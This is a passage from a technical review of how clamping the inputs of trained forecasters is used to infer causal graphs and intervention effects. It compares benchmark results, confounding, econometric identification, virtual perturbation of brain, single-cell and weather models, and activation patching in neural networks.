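The experiments probed four kinds of forecaster: a plain feed-forward network (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and *CausalFormer* (2024), a transformer designed for causal discovery. CausalFormer has its own method for extracting a graph from the trained network, which passes credit for a forecast back through the layers to the inputs and weights it by the gradients. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. A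 perfect graph scores 1.

| Data | CausalFormer, own reading | MLP, clamped | CNN, clamped | LSTM, clamped | CausalFormer, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Mediator | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| V | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Fork | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

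The comparison also included four other neural methods, cMLP, cLSTM, TCDF and CUTS. In every row, one of the clamped forecasters scores best, but not always the same one. The CNN leads on three of the small structures but is near the bottom on Lorenz-96. A user with no known graph to check against wouldn't know which forecaster to trust.

On Lorenz-96, applying the same clamps to the same data gives scores from 0.48 to 0.73, depending on the forecaster. This spread doesn't undermine the method as a probe of models, because a property of the predictor should change when the predictor does. It is a problem only for someone who wants to treat the graph as a description of the atmosphere.

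Some of these scores are also no better than a trivial answer would get. In Lorenz-96, each variable depends on itself and three others, so 40 of the 100 possible links are real. Reporting all 100 would score 0.57, more than the clamped MLP, CNN or LSTM achieved. In the fork, one series drives two others, and all three appear to depend on their own pasts. Reporting only the three self-links would score 0.75, the same as the clamped CausalFormer.

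#### Links and delays

Comparing the two readings of CausalFormer is the best test of clamping, because both use the same type of forecaster. Clamping raised F1 by a median of 0.014, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.124). The paper describes the improvements as "consistently non-negative", but it also acknowledges that average F1 on the fork fell from 0.79 to 0.75.

Delay estimates improved far more. Precision of delay is the share of correctly found links that also have the right delay. Across the 50 datasets with known delays, clamping raised it by a median of 0.30 (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶).

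| Data | CausalFormer, own reading | CausalFormer, clamped | TCDF | cMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Diamond | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Mediator | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| V | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Fork | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

This is good evidence that the forecaster's outputs contain timing information that the original reading missed. However, cMLP found delays better than clamping did on all five kinds of data. These comparisons also depend heavily on how researchers run each method. *CausalFormer* had reported a delay precision of only 0.45 for cMLP on Lorenz-96.

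On the fMRI data, Redden and colleagues broke the errors down further. They added PCMCI+, a classical method that checks which series become independent when others are held fixed. The last column gives the number of links an analyst would have to add or remove to correct the graph, divided by the number of real links. A reversed link counts twice.

| Method | Real links found | Reported links that are false | Corrections needed per real link |
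|---|---|---|---|
| TCDF | 57% | 41% | 0.82 |
| PCMCI+ | 61% | 31% | 0.73 |
| CausalFormer, own reading | 57% | 27% | 0.69 |
| CausalFormer, clamped | 63% | 23% | 0.67 |

The clamped version is ahead on all three measures, but its lead over CausalFormer's own method is small compared with the variation between datasets (standard deviations of 0.16 or more). Even the best of these graphs misses over a third of the real links.

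#### How much the clamps contribute

The selection step alone might produce good graphs. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the recorded changes, so that a change caused by clamping one series could be credited to another, and built graphs from the shuffled numbers. Scores dropped sharply on the larger fMRI systems, so the graphs there depended on information from the clamps. Scores fell only slightly on small systems such as Lorenz-96, which have so many real links among so few variables that a graph can score respectably without much information from the clamps. The fMRI results therefore deserve more weight.

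Qbic's choice of how many links to keep worked well on the fMRI data. The graph it chose reached on average 91% of the best F1 possible at any cut-off in the same ranking of links. But if the clamps rank false links at the top, no cut-off can remove them without also removing the true links ranked below them.

High scores on simulated data show that the assumptions held well enough in those simulations. They don't make the causal graph identifiable from a forecaster in general, because simulations seldom include the hidden causes and slow measurements that make real data hard. Butler and colleagues warn in their tutorial that some simulators also leave accidental clues to the causal order, such as differences in variance, that a method can exploit. They report that most methods do poorly on CausalRivers, a recent benchmark built from real measurements.

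### How the design shapes the graph

Redden and colleagues always clamp at time 0. They argue that in a roughly stationary system, clamping at any other time would give an equivalent response apart from effects at the boundary, but time 0 is itself the boundary. In the original CausalFormer, an early layer divides its sums by the number of steps so far, so it divides the effect of a clamp at the first step by 2 one step later and by 3 two steps later. If the tested version kept that layer, the clamps would favour short delays.

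A non-linear forecaster's responses can also differ over time even when the series is stationary, because they depend on the other inputs at that moment. If a forecaster multiplies X by Z and Z is 0 at time 0, clamping X at that time doesn't change the forecast.

The size of the clamp varies too. In the worked example, X started at 0.5 and rose to 1. If X had started at 0.95, the clamp would have raised it by only 0.05, and the strength of its link to Y would have been 0.04 instead of 0.40, weaker than the link from Z to Y. Dividing each change by the size of its clamp and averaging over many clamp times would fix most of this, but would require more runs.

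Taking the largest change favours effects concentrated at one delay. An influence of 0.2 at each of three delays ranks below a single influence of 0.3, though its total is twice as large. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss interactions because it clamps one series at a time.

**One direction per pair.** The rule gives a tidy graph but rules out feedback between two series, which is common in nature. Lorenz-96 is an example. Its equation for variable i is

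rate of change of xᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) × xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

where F is a constant. Each variable depends on the neighbour on either side, so all ten pairs of neighbours affect each other in both directions. Keeping one direction loses 10 of the 40 real links before the test begins and limits F1 to about 0.86.

Granger's ordering argument requires causes to precede their effects, but this forecaster can use the present values of the other series. Suppose two series each have variance 1 and are connected only by a same-time correlation of 0.5. The best forecast of each is half the present value of the other, so a unit clamp on either one immediately moves the forecast of the other by 0.5. The method would keep whichever direction had the slightly larger effect, perhaps only because one series started further from its maximum. Butler and colleagues note that same-time effects are often a sign that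 the data were sampled too slowly to show which change came first.

To compute Qbic, the analyst runs the forecaster with whole series masked. These inputs are off-support because the training data always included every series. The error can rise because the forecaster handles a blank series badly, even if it would have done well without that series after retraining. Hooker and Mentch found the same problem with shuffled columns. A sudden jump to the maximum in an otherwise smooth brain signal is also unlike anything in the training data.

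Redden and colleagues train every forecaster to minimise squared error, so each one learns to predict the average next value. A series that makes another more volatile without changing its average will have no effect on such a forecast. Muhammad and colleagues built test data in which every link between series was of this kind. A model trained on squared error ranked real links above false ones 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When the same design was also trained to predict the variance, it ranked them correctly every time.

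### A hidden driver

Suppose that H is white noise, meaning that its values at different times are unrelated, and that nobody records it. It reaches X after one step and Y after two:

Xₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Hₜ₋₂ + noise

All the noise terms, including H, are independent and have variance 1. X has no effect on Y. But yesterday's X and today's Y both contain the same value of H, so X is useful for predicting Y. Half of the variance of X comes from H, and the best forecast is

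forecast of Yₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁

Adding past values of X to the forecast of Y reduces the variance of the forecast error from 2 to 1.5, so X Granger-causes Y. Raising X by one unit in the predictor's input raises the forecast of Y one step later by 0.5, but raising the real X by one unit doesn't change Y.

The output shows no sign of a problem. Past values of Y don't help predict X, so the graph has a single arrow from X to Y with a delay of one step. A longer record would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. As with a hidden cause in tabular data, recording H and adding it to the inputs would correct the clamp effect to 0.

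*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) proves, under some further assumptions, that a hidden common cause can produce a one-way Granger link only if it reaches the apparent cause before the apparent effect. It therefore suggests discarding pairs of series that seem to affect each other. This removes some false links and some real ones, including every link between neighbours in Lorenz-96, but it wouldn't remove the one-way link from X to Y. Causal-INSIGHT keeps the stronger arrow of a two-way pair, which is worse in this respect because it removes the sign of a possible hidden cause.

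The effect of a hidden driver varies in practice. When Muhammad and colleagues hid a common cause in linear data, it inflated the scores of links between the series it affected, but it had little effect in Lorenz-96 data. Setting X at random while collecting the data is a more reliable protection because it breaks the connection between X and H. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* uses interventions for this reason.

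### Impulse responses in econometrics

Economists have long faced the same problem with vector autoregressions, which predict each series as a weighted sum of recent values of all the series. They use these models to calculate impulse responses, which show how a one-off shock affects the series over time. Unlike the clamps in Causal-INSIGHT, an impulse response feeds each changed forecast into the next step. In the three-series example, raising X by 0.5 would raise Y by 0.40 after two steps and therefore Z by 0.24 after three.

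Deciding what counts as a shock to one series is difficult. The fitted model, called the reduced form, leaves a forecast error for each series at each step, and these errors are usually correlated. If interest rates and prices both tend to be higher than expected in the same month, a surprise in one usually comes with a surprise in the other. Economists want to know the effects of structural shocks, which are independent of one another and have separate origins.

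Suppose that two errors, e₁ and e₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent shocks with variance 1. Both of these systems fit:

Variable 1 first: e₁ = u₁ and e₂ = 0.5u₁ + 0.87u₂

Variable 2 first: e₂ = u₂ and e₁ = 0.5u₂ + 0.87u₁

In the first system, a unit shock to variable 1 immediately moves variable 2 by 0.5, while in the second it has no effect on variable 2 until the next step at the earliest. Both systems imply the same variances and correlation, so if the errors are normally distributed, no amount of data could distinguish them.

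This way of splitting the errors is the Cholesky method. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that the order of the variables determines which can affect which within a single time step, and that choosing this order is an economic decision, not just a statistical one. *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) calls such prior knowledge "identifying assumptions", the standard term. For example, an economist might argue that a central bank sees this month's prices before it sets rates, while prices take longer to react to rates.

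*Principled Identification of Structural Dynamic Models* (2025) notes that critics sometimes call the order partly arbitrary. It proposes choosing independent shocks that correlate as closely as possible with the original errors, which requires no order. For this pair, that rule gives an immediate effect of about 0.26 in each direction. This is a third answer from the same data, and it is correct only if the real shocks satisfy the rule.

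Econometricians customarily state the order they assume. Clamping a forecaster with same-time inputs gives 0.5 in both directions without requiring the user to specify an order, so users can easily forget that the causal question is still open.

An analyst also has to say what kind of intervention the forecast is about. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a thesis on causal inference over time, distinguishes interventions that add to a variable from those that force its value. Take a series in which each value is half the last one plus noise. Adding 1 at every step eventually raises the series' average by 2, because half of each addition carries over to the next step. Holding the series 1 above its usual average raises the average by 1. Clamping the series at a single time step matches neither of these sustained interventions.

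A neural network used in place of the linear model still needs assumptions, and its responses can be less stable. Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge (2026), in *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, warn that flexible forecasters can predict well and still give impulse responses that oscillate or change sign. Using data on democracy in many countries, they first learn a Granger network, keeping only links whose removal makes forecasts worse, and then fit a second model that uses only those links, with strengths that vary over time. They treat the network as a structural hypothesis and say that it doesn't consist of identified causal effects. It seems right to treat a graph from Causal-INSIGHT the same way.

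### Forecasts under an intervention

*Amortized Interventional Forecasting for Multivariate CIR Processes* (2026) points out that even large pretrained forecasters estimate the future given the past, not the future after someone sets a variable. It instead trains a model on many simulated causal systems, so that the user doesn't have to supply a graph for a new system. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) generates such training data, pairing an ordinary run of each simulated system with one in which an intervention changes a single variable. A model trained this way can learn how interventions usually affect a system, but its predictions for a new system still depend on the simulations being similar enough to it.

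The alternative is to give the forecaster a causal graph. Wu, Xie and Qiu (2025), in *DoFlow*, train a separate generative model for each series, which sees only the history of that series and of its direct causes in the graph. To forecast under do(X = x), the program:

1. Summarises the recorded past of every series.
2. Moves forward one step, replacing the forecast of X with x and generating the other series as usual.
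3. Adds all these values to the histories and repeats.

The change reaches everything downstream of X and nothing else. The method assumes a correct graph, no feedback loops between series, no hidden common causes, and no effects within a single time step.

Wu and colleagues compared DoFlow with six established forecasters on simulated systems. In one system, where the series formed a tree and the noise was additive, the models performed similarly on ordinary forecasts, with an error of 0.57 for DoFlow and 0.58 to 0.65 for the others. Under interventions, DoFlow's error was 0.54, while the others' ranged from 0.74 to 1.23.

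The graph can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers also trained the other forecasters separately for each series and gave them that series' direct causes. Wu and colleagues attribute DoFlow's advantage to how it carries an intervention forward through its summaries of the past. The other forecasters, built for a different task, may also have adapted badly to this one.

Evidence from real systems is more limited. Given the turbine signals from an actual outage at a hydroelectric plant, DoFlow predicted the spikes that followed in the generator signals. The forecast is useful, but the outage was not an experiment, so whatever stopped the turbine could also have affected the generator by another route.

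For the hidden driver, DoFlow's prediction would depend entirely on the graph. If the analyst draws an arrow from X to Y, the model for Y learns the same slope of 0.5 as any other forecaster, and DoFlow predicts that raising X by one unit will raise Y by 0.5. If the analyst leaves the arrow out, the model for Y does not take X as input, and the predicted effect is 0. The second prediction is correct for the intervention, although the model's error variance on ordinary data is 2 instead of 1.5.

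## Clamping compared with real interventions

Doctors can stimulate only a few sites in any one patient's brain, and nobody can rerun last week's weather with a slightly different starting wind. Researchers therefore perturb trained predictors of brains, cells and the atmosphere instead. In each field, they can compare the results with something outside the predictor, though not always with a real experiment.

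### Stimulating a model of the brain

Neuroscientists use the term effective connectivity for the causal influence of one brain region on another. Functional connectivity is only the correlation between their activity. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain*, estimate effective connectivity from fMRI scans of people at rest. Their method, Neural Perturbational Inference (NPI), trains a small neural network for each person to predict the next activity of every region from the last three time steps. They then add a fixed amount Δ to the latest value of region i, leave the other inputs alone, and run the network again:

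Influence of i on j = average over t of [forecast of j with Δ added to i at time t − original forecast of j]

A positive result means that region i excites region j, and a negative result means that i inhibits j. For the scans, Δ is half a standard deviation of the signal, so the clamped value is rarely extreme. Averaging over every recorded moment also avoids Causal-INSIGHT's dependence on a single clamp time. But because the average is signed, opposite effects can cancel.

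Luo and colleagues first tested NPI on a simulated recurrent network with random connections, where they knew the true effects because they could perturb the simulation itself. The correlation between NPI's estimates and the true effects was 0.95, well above the correlation for Granger causality. On nine kinds of small simulated fMRI network, with 5 to 10 regions each, NPI distinguished real connections from absent ones almost perfectly. *FAST-Brain* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.956 for a newer model, also on data from a simulated recurrent network.

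The recurrent network was a favourable case because the training data included every unit and each unit had its own independent noise, so no hidden driver could create a false link. The result shows that, when the assumptions behind a causal reading hold, a network can learn a system's dynamics from undisturbed recordings and clamps can recover them.

Luo and colleagues checked NPI's map against data from 613 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Doctors had sent electrical pulses into one site at a time and recorded the responses elsewhere. NPI's map, averaged over 800 healthy people, had a correlation of 0.33 with these responses, compared with 0.20 for functional connectivity. So a straight-line fit to NPI's map would explain about 11% of the variation in the responses, and a fit to functional connectivity about 4%.

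The paper concludes that NPI accurately reflects how stimulation spreads, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.33. But even a perfect method might not score much higher, because the two maps come from different people and different instruments. The scans measure blood oxygen every 0.72 seconds, while the electrodes record electrical responses within milliseconds. Functional connectivity is also an easy baseline to beat, because correlation is symmetric and can't represent a one-way influence. Distance between regions would be another useful baseline, because a pulse is likely to affect nearby regions most.

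NPI's maps were stable too. Networks trained from different random starts gave similar maps for the same person, and average maps from two separate groups of people had a correlation of 0.86. But stable maps can still be wrong, because an unrecorded brain area that drives two recorded regions would produce the same false link in every group. Luo and colleagues included 19 deeper regions in training to reduce this risk, although they analysed only the 360 cortical regions.

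#### A criticism from a rival method

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model for Estimating Effective Connectivity Using Virtual Neurostimulation*, perturb a biophysical simulation of the brain instead of a neural network, and they report that NPI finds too many links. They compared the methods on scans of 23 people, using seven regions of the medial temporal lobe in each hemisphere, which gives 42 possible one-way links per hemisphere. They checked the results against links supported by earlier studies, not against the effects of real stimulation.

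| | Supported links found | Unsupported links correctly left out |
|---|---|---|
| NPI, left side | 84% | 26% |
| NPI, right side | 100% | 21% |
| Rival method, left side | 75% | 52% |
| Rival method, right side | 72% | 50% |

NPI's rates imply that it reported 33 of the 42 possible links on the left and 37 on the right, of which 17 and 19 were false. That is a serious failing for anyone who wants to know which regions are unconnected. The rival method did only slightly better, classifying 26 pairs correctly on the left and 25 on the right, compared with NPI's 22 and 23. Reporting no links at all would have been correct for 23 and 24 pairs.

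NPI also gives each link a strength, so the number of false links depends on the cut-off for counting a link as present. Each person's data had only 421 time points, and Luo and colleagues had found that NPI needs a lot of data.

#### What resting recordings leave out

A larger dataset would not solve a more basic problem, which is that recordings at rest contain no stimulation. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, illustrate this with simulated systems that have two stable states:

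rate of change of x = −(ax³ − cx − d) + bu + noise

Here u is the stimulation and b is the system's sensitivity to it. At rest u is 0, so b has no effect on the recordings. Suppose a and c are 1, d is 0, and two patients differ only in b, which is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. We could not tell them apart from resting recordings. Ignoring noise, stimulation must add more than about 0.385 to the rate of change to move x from the lower state to the upper one. A steady stimulation of 0.5 adds 0.25 in the first patient, who stays in the lower state, and 0.5 in the second, who switches to the upper one.

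NPI does not need b because it changes a region's activity directly. A doctor using its map would still have to find out how much activity a given current produces in the patient.

García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical networks on 60 such systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on stimulated runs. They then adapted each network to 20 new systems. With only two to five measurements per new system, the network trained on stimulated runs predicted responses more accurately. Stimulated runs also visit states that undisturbed runs rarely reach, so the researchers tested the effects of stimulation and of the extra states separately. Networks trained with stimulation but without the extra states had about half the error of those trained with the extra states but without stimulation.

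The advantage shrank as measurements of the new system accumulated, and a simple equation of the right form, fitted from scratch, became competitive. The networks also learned from noise-free values of the equation. The experiment supports the argument about b, but it doesn't test any model of a real brain.

### Deleting genes in a model of the cell

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the expression of each gene in a cell, which is the amount of RNA the cell has made from it. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on large collections of these measurements. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes how researchers use such models to imitate a gene deletion. They set the gene's expression to zero in the input and look at the predicted expression of the other genes. To measure the actual effect, biologists disable or suppress the gene in living cells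 with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and then sequence the cells.

If a model was trained only on undisturbed cells, clamping a gene to zero in the model will probably have different effects from deleting that gene in a real cell. If a third gene switches on both A and B, setting A to zero lowers the predicted level of B, even though deleting A from a real cell would not change B. Clamping can also give the model an input unlike its training data, because it leaves the other genes unchanged, whereas a real cell adjusts many of them when it loses an important gene. The zero is also ambiguous, because sequencing misses much of a cell's RNA, so a zero in the training data often means that the instrument failed to detect the gene.

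#### Models that have seen interventions

Many published comparisons instead test models trained on real interventions. *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction* took scGPT and scFoundation models trained on ordinary cells and fine-tuned them on CRISPR experiments. The models' input is an unperturbed cell plus a signal that identifies the perturbed gene. Changing that signal is not the same as setting an expression level to zero, because the model has learned from real experiments what tends to follow the signal.

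These models therefore have information about interventions that a model of undisturbed cells lacks, yet two 2025 studies found that they did not outperform simple baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five large pretrained models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple alternatives. None of the seven was better at predicting the effects of single or double perturbations. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods.

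*Systema* shows how simple a competitive baseline can be. Its "perturbed mean" is the average expression of all the perturbed cells in the training data, so its prediction is the same whichever gene is targeted. Suppose a gene has a level of 10 in undisturbed cells, 6 after deleting gene A and 7 after deleting gene B. With equal numbers of cells, the perturbed mean predicts 6.5 after deleting gene C. If the true level is 6, this is a good prediction, even though it uses no information about C. The baseline works because different deletions often cause similar changes.

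For two deletions at once, the "matching mean" averages the results of the two single deletions. If one deletion lowers a gene's level from 10 to 6 and the other leaves it at 10, the prediction for both together is 8, whereas adding the effects would give 6. Across ten datasets, these baselines performed about as well as scGPT and two other established methods, GEARS and CPA. Averaging single effects can't represent an interaction between genes, so equal performance is no evidence that a model predicts interactions.

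The pattern extends beyond genetic changes. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* examines predictions of how a group of cells will respond to a stimulus when the training data show only other groups responding to it. A correction that uses no neural network matched or beat the deep models on four datasets.

These failures can't come from a lack of interventions in the training data. More likely, the experiments cover too few genes for the models to learn what would happen with a new one, or a model can score well on the usual measures by predicting the shared response. The review calls the question open because the large models do better on the measures used in some recent benchmarks. It recommends choosing a measure that suits the intended use. A drug developer looking for the one gene with an unusual effect would learn nothing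 from the perturbed mean, however well it scored.

There is less evidence about models trained only on unperturbed cells. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Data Analysis* compares several pretrained models without training them further. For models that can't predict perturbed expression, it uses a linear regression on the model's internal summary of a cell. Geneformer, scFoundation and scGPT did best, while tGPT had very large errors on two datasets. But the regression learns from measured perturbations, so a good score doesn't show that setting a gene to zero in the original model would give the right answer.

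### Disturbing a weather forecast

Learned weather models take the state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast, so a change to the starting state can spread through the whole system. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model and contains no experiments.

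Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, introduced local disturbances into the model Pangu-Weather. The effects spread outwards from the source, much as they do in the atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents it.

In one test, the researchers lowered the pressure in a region without adding any wind. Air first moved towards the low, then turned over about six hours until it blew almost parallel to the pressure contours, as expected from the Earth's rotation. In another test, they placed weak low-pressure systems over the subtropical Atlantic. These grew into hurricanes only if the initial drop in pressure exceeded about 5 hectopascals. One storm had previously intensified rapidly, but it died away when they removed all the moisture from the air.

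These results are impressive because the starting states were unlike the training data. Hakim and Masanam began with a seasonal average, which is smoother than the weather on any actual day, and no real atmosphere is completely dry. But they judged the responses against theory and earlier research, without running the same tests in a physics-based model, so the comparison supports the general form and timing of the responses more than their exact size.

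#### Very small disturbances

In physics-based models, by contrast, a tiny disturbance grows extremely fast in areas of storms and heavy rain, then spreads to larger scales until it affects the weather everywhere. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six learned models. They started each model from five states that differed by 0.1% of the uncertainty in current weather analyses, and measured how far the predicted winds diverged. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model, at four resolutions. At the highest resolution, the variance between ICON's five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

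They also varied the size of the starting differences and measured how long the forecasts took to diverge past a fixed threshold. If differences always double in a day, halving them at the start gains a day of useful forecast, so better measurements could extend the forecast without limit. If small differences grow faster than large ones, the gain from each further halving shrinks towards zero, and there is a limit to how far ahead the forecast can be useful.

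| Model and processor | Early growth of tiny differences | Apparent limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on a GPU | Slightly faster, from numerical noise | Unclear |
| NeuralGCM on a GPU | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast on a CPU | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
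| GraphCast on a GPU | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |

The fast growth in some models had little to do with storms, although those models look better at first. GPUs, the processors that normally run these models, round numbers more coarsely, and the rounding errors can be larger than the disturbance. GPUs can also give slightly different outputs for identical inputs, so a clamp is no longer an exact experiment. Running a model twice from the same starting state would reveal the random part of the error.

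After about two days, the differences were larger and grew at similar rates in all the models, including ICON. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because the uncertainty in real measurements is far larger than the disturbances they tested. The missing effect matters more when scientists use such a model to study how predictable the atmosphere is.

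#### Better forecasts with a less realistic response

Selz and Craig blame the training data. The errors in the recorded atmospheric states are about a thousand times as large as the disturbances, so models can't learn from the data what such a small disturbance would do. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for its missing detail. Their models lacked the butterfly effect even when trained on a simulated climate, whose recorded states contain no measurement error.

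They tested their explanation on a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but didn't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest time step produced rapid growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

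The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small disturbances grew slowly in it. In the 1-hour version they grew almost as they do in ICON, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this growth is the true butterfly effect. The fastest growth was not always in areas of rain, and at the smallest scales the forecasts diverged by more than is physically possible.

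In these tests, the versions with better forecasts responded to the clamp less like the physical system, so accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how a model will respond to this kind of intervention.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run backwards in time. One gave useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a forecasting model of the same design. Prediction works in both directions, as it does with grades and hours of study. Clamping today's wind in the backward model would change its estimate of last week's storms, even though today's wind didn't cause them.

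In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied four newer models that use built-in random noise to generate many possible forecasts. They conclude that these models also reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences poorly. Their evidence is strongest for the randomised version of NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, its forecasts began much closer together than those of the physics-based comparison and did not spread apart as expected. The other three models' forecasts already differed at that scale by about as much as they ever would, leaving no rapid growth to observe. The differences came from random noise rather than a chosen disturbance, so the study did not clamp the starting state.

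#### A simulator as the standard

ICON is only a stand-in for an experiment. It solves the equations of air motion but uses simplified formulas for processes too small for its grid, and nobody can check its answer by changing one gust of wind in the real atmosphere and rerunning the same week. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a learned model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a numerical one. Selz and Craig still trust the physics-based model more on this question, which seems reasonable because its results were broadly the same at all four resolutions, while the learned models disagreed with one another. No outside standard is needed to see that a response is not evidence about the atmosphere if it disappears when the same program runs on another chip.

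### Comparing the three fields

| Case | Interventions in the training data | Distance of the clamp from the data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPI on a simulated network | None | Moderate changes to recorded states | Direct perturbation of the simulator |
| NPI on brain scans | None | Half a standard deviation | Electrical stimulation of other people; links from earlier studies |
| Gene set to zero, model of undisturbed cells | None | Often far, as other genes stay unchanged | CRISPR experiments, but little direct testing |
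| Cell models trained further on CRISPR data | Yes | New genes or new pairs of genes | CRISPR experiments |
| Large disturbances in Pangu-Weather | None | Far | Theory and earlier research |
| Tiny disturbances in six weather models | None | Very close | Physics-based simulator |

Staying near the data did not guarantee a realistic response. Pangu-Weather responded realistically to a completely dry atmosphere but not to a disturbance far smaller than the errors in its training data. A clamp can be too small as well as too large, because a model can't learn how outcomes differ between two starting states that its data can't distinguish. However, the tests were not equally strict, since Hakim and Masanam looked for the right pattern, while Selz and Craig measured growth that should span several orders of magnitude.

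NPI's correlation was 0.95 in a simulator that met the method's assumptions and 0.33 against real stimulation. The drop can't be attributed to hidden causes alone, because the second comparison also involved different people and instruments. Stimulating the same patients whose scans trained the networks would separate these explanations.

The CRISPR benchmarks are the most demanding of these checks because they compare predictions with the results of real manipulations of cells and include baselines that use almost no information about the manipulated gene. Without one of these baselines, the perturbed mean, the deep models' scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the models had learned how genes affect one another.

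## Interventions on activations inside a network

Researchers who study a network for its own sake have no outside system, such as a coast, cell or brain, to compare it with. They can set any activation (the value an internal unit takes during a run) and let the rest of the network continue from there. Like clamping an input, this is a real experiment on the network, so its effect on the output can be computed exactly. It remains uncertain what the edit shows about how the network works, and mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, depends on the answer.

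### Three kinds of edit in one small network

The following network decides whether two binary inputs are different. It has two hidden units, O and N:

O = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

N = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = O − N

It answers "different" if the score is above 1/2, and "same" otherwise.

| Inputs | O | N | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Different |
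| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same |

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting the unit to zero. With both inputs at 1, ablating N raises the score from 0 to 1 and changes the answer. With inputs 1 and 0, ablating N changes nothing because N is already 0. Researchers can also replace a unit's activation with its average over many inputs, or with its value from another input chosen at random, and the choice of replacement can change the result. With inputs 1 and 0, setting O to zero changes the answer to "same". But if the four possible inputs are equally common, O averages 0.75, and setting it to that average gives a score of 0.75, so the answer is still right.

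Activation patching takes the replacement value from a specific second run. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on a clean input and store every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted input, which lacks the information that matters for the behaviour.
3. Repeat one of these runs with a single component's activation copied from the other.

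Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, scores restoration as

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

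Suppose the clean inputs are 1 and 0, and the corrupted inputs are 0 and 0. Copying O from the clean run raises the score from 0 to 1, while copying N leaves it at 0. If the corrupted inputs are 1 and 1 instead, copying N restores the score, and copying O has no effect because O is the same in both runs. Two researchers who choose different corrupted inputs could therefore patch the same network correctly and disagree about which unit matters.

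Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements an entire proposed algorithm. A researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, then performs interchange interventions. In each one, the researcher sets a variable to the value it has for another input, makes the matching swap inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The share of interventions in which they do is the interchange intervention accuracy.

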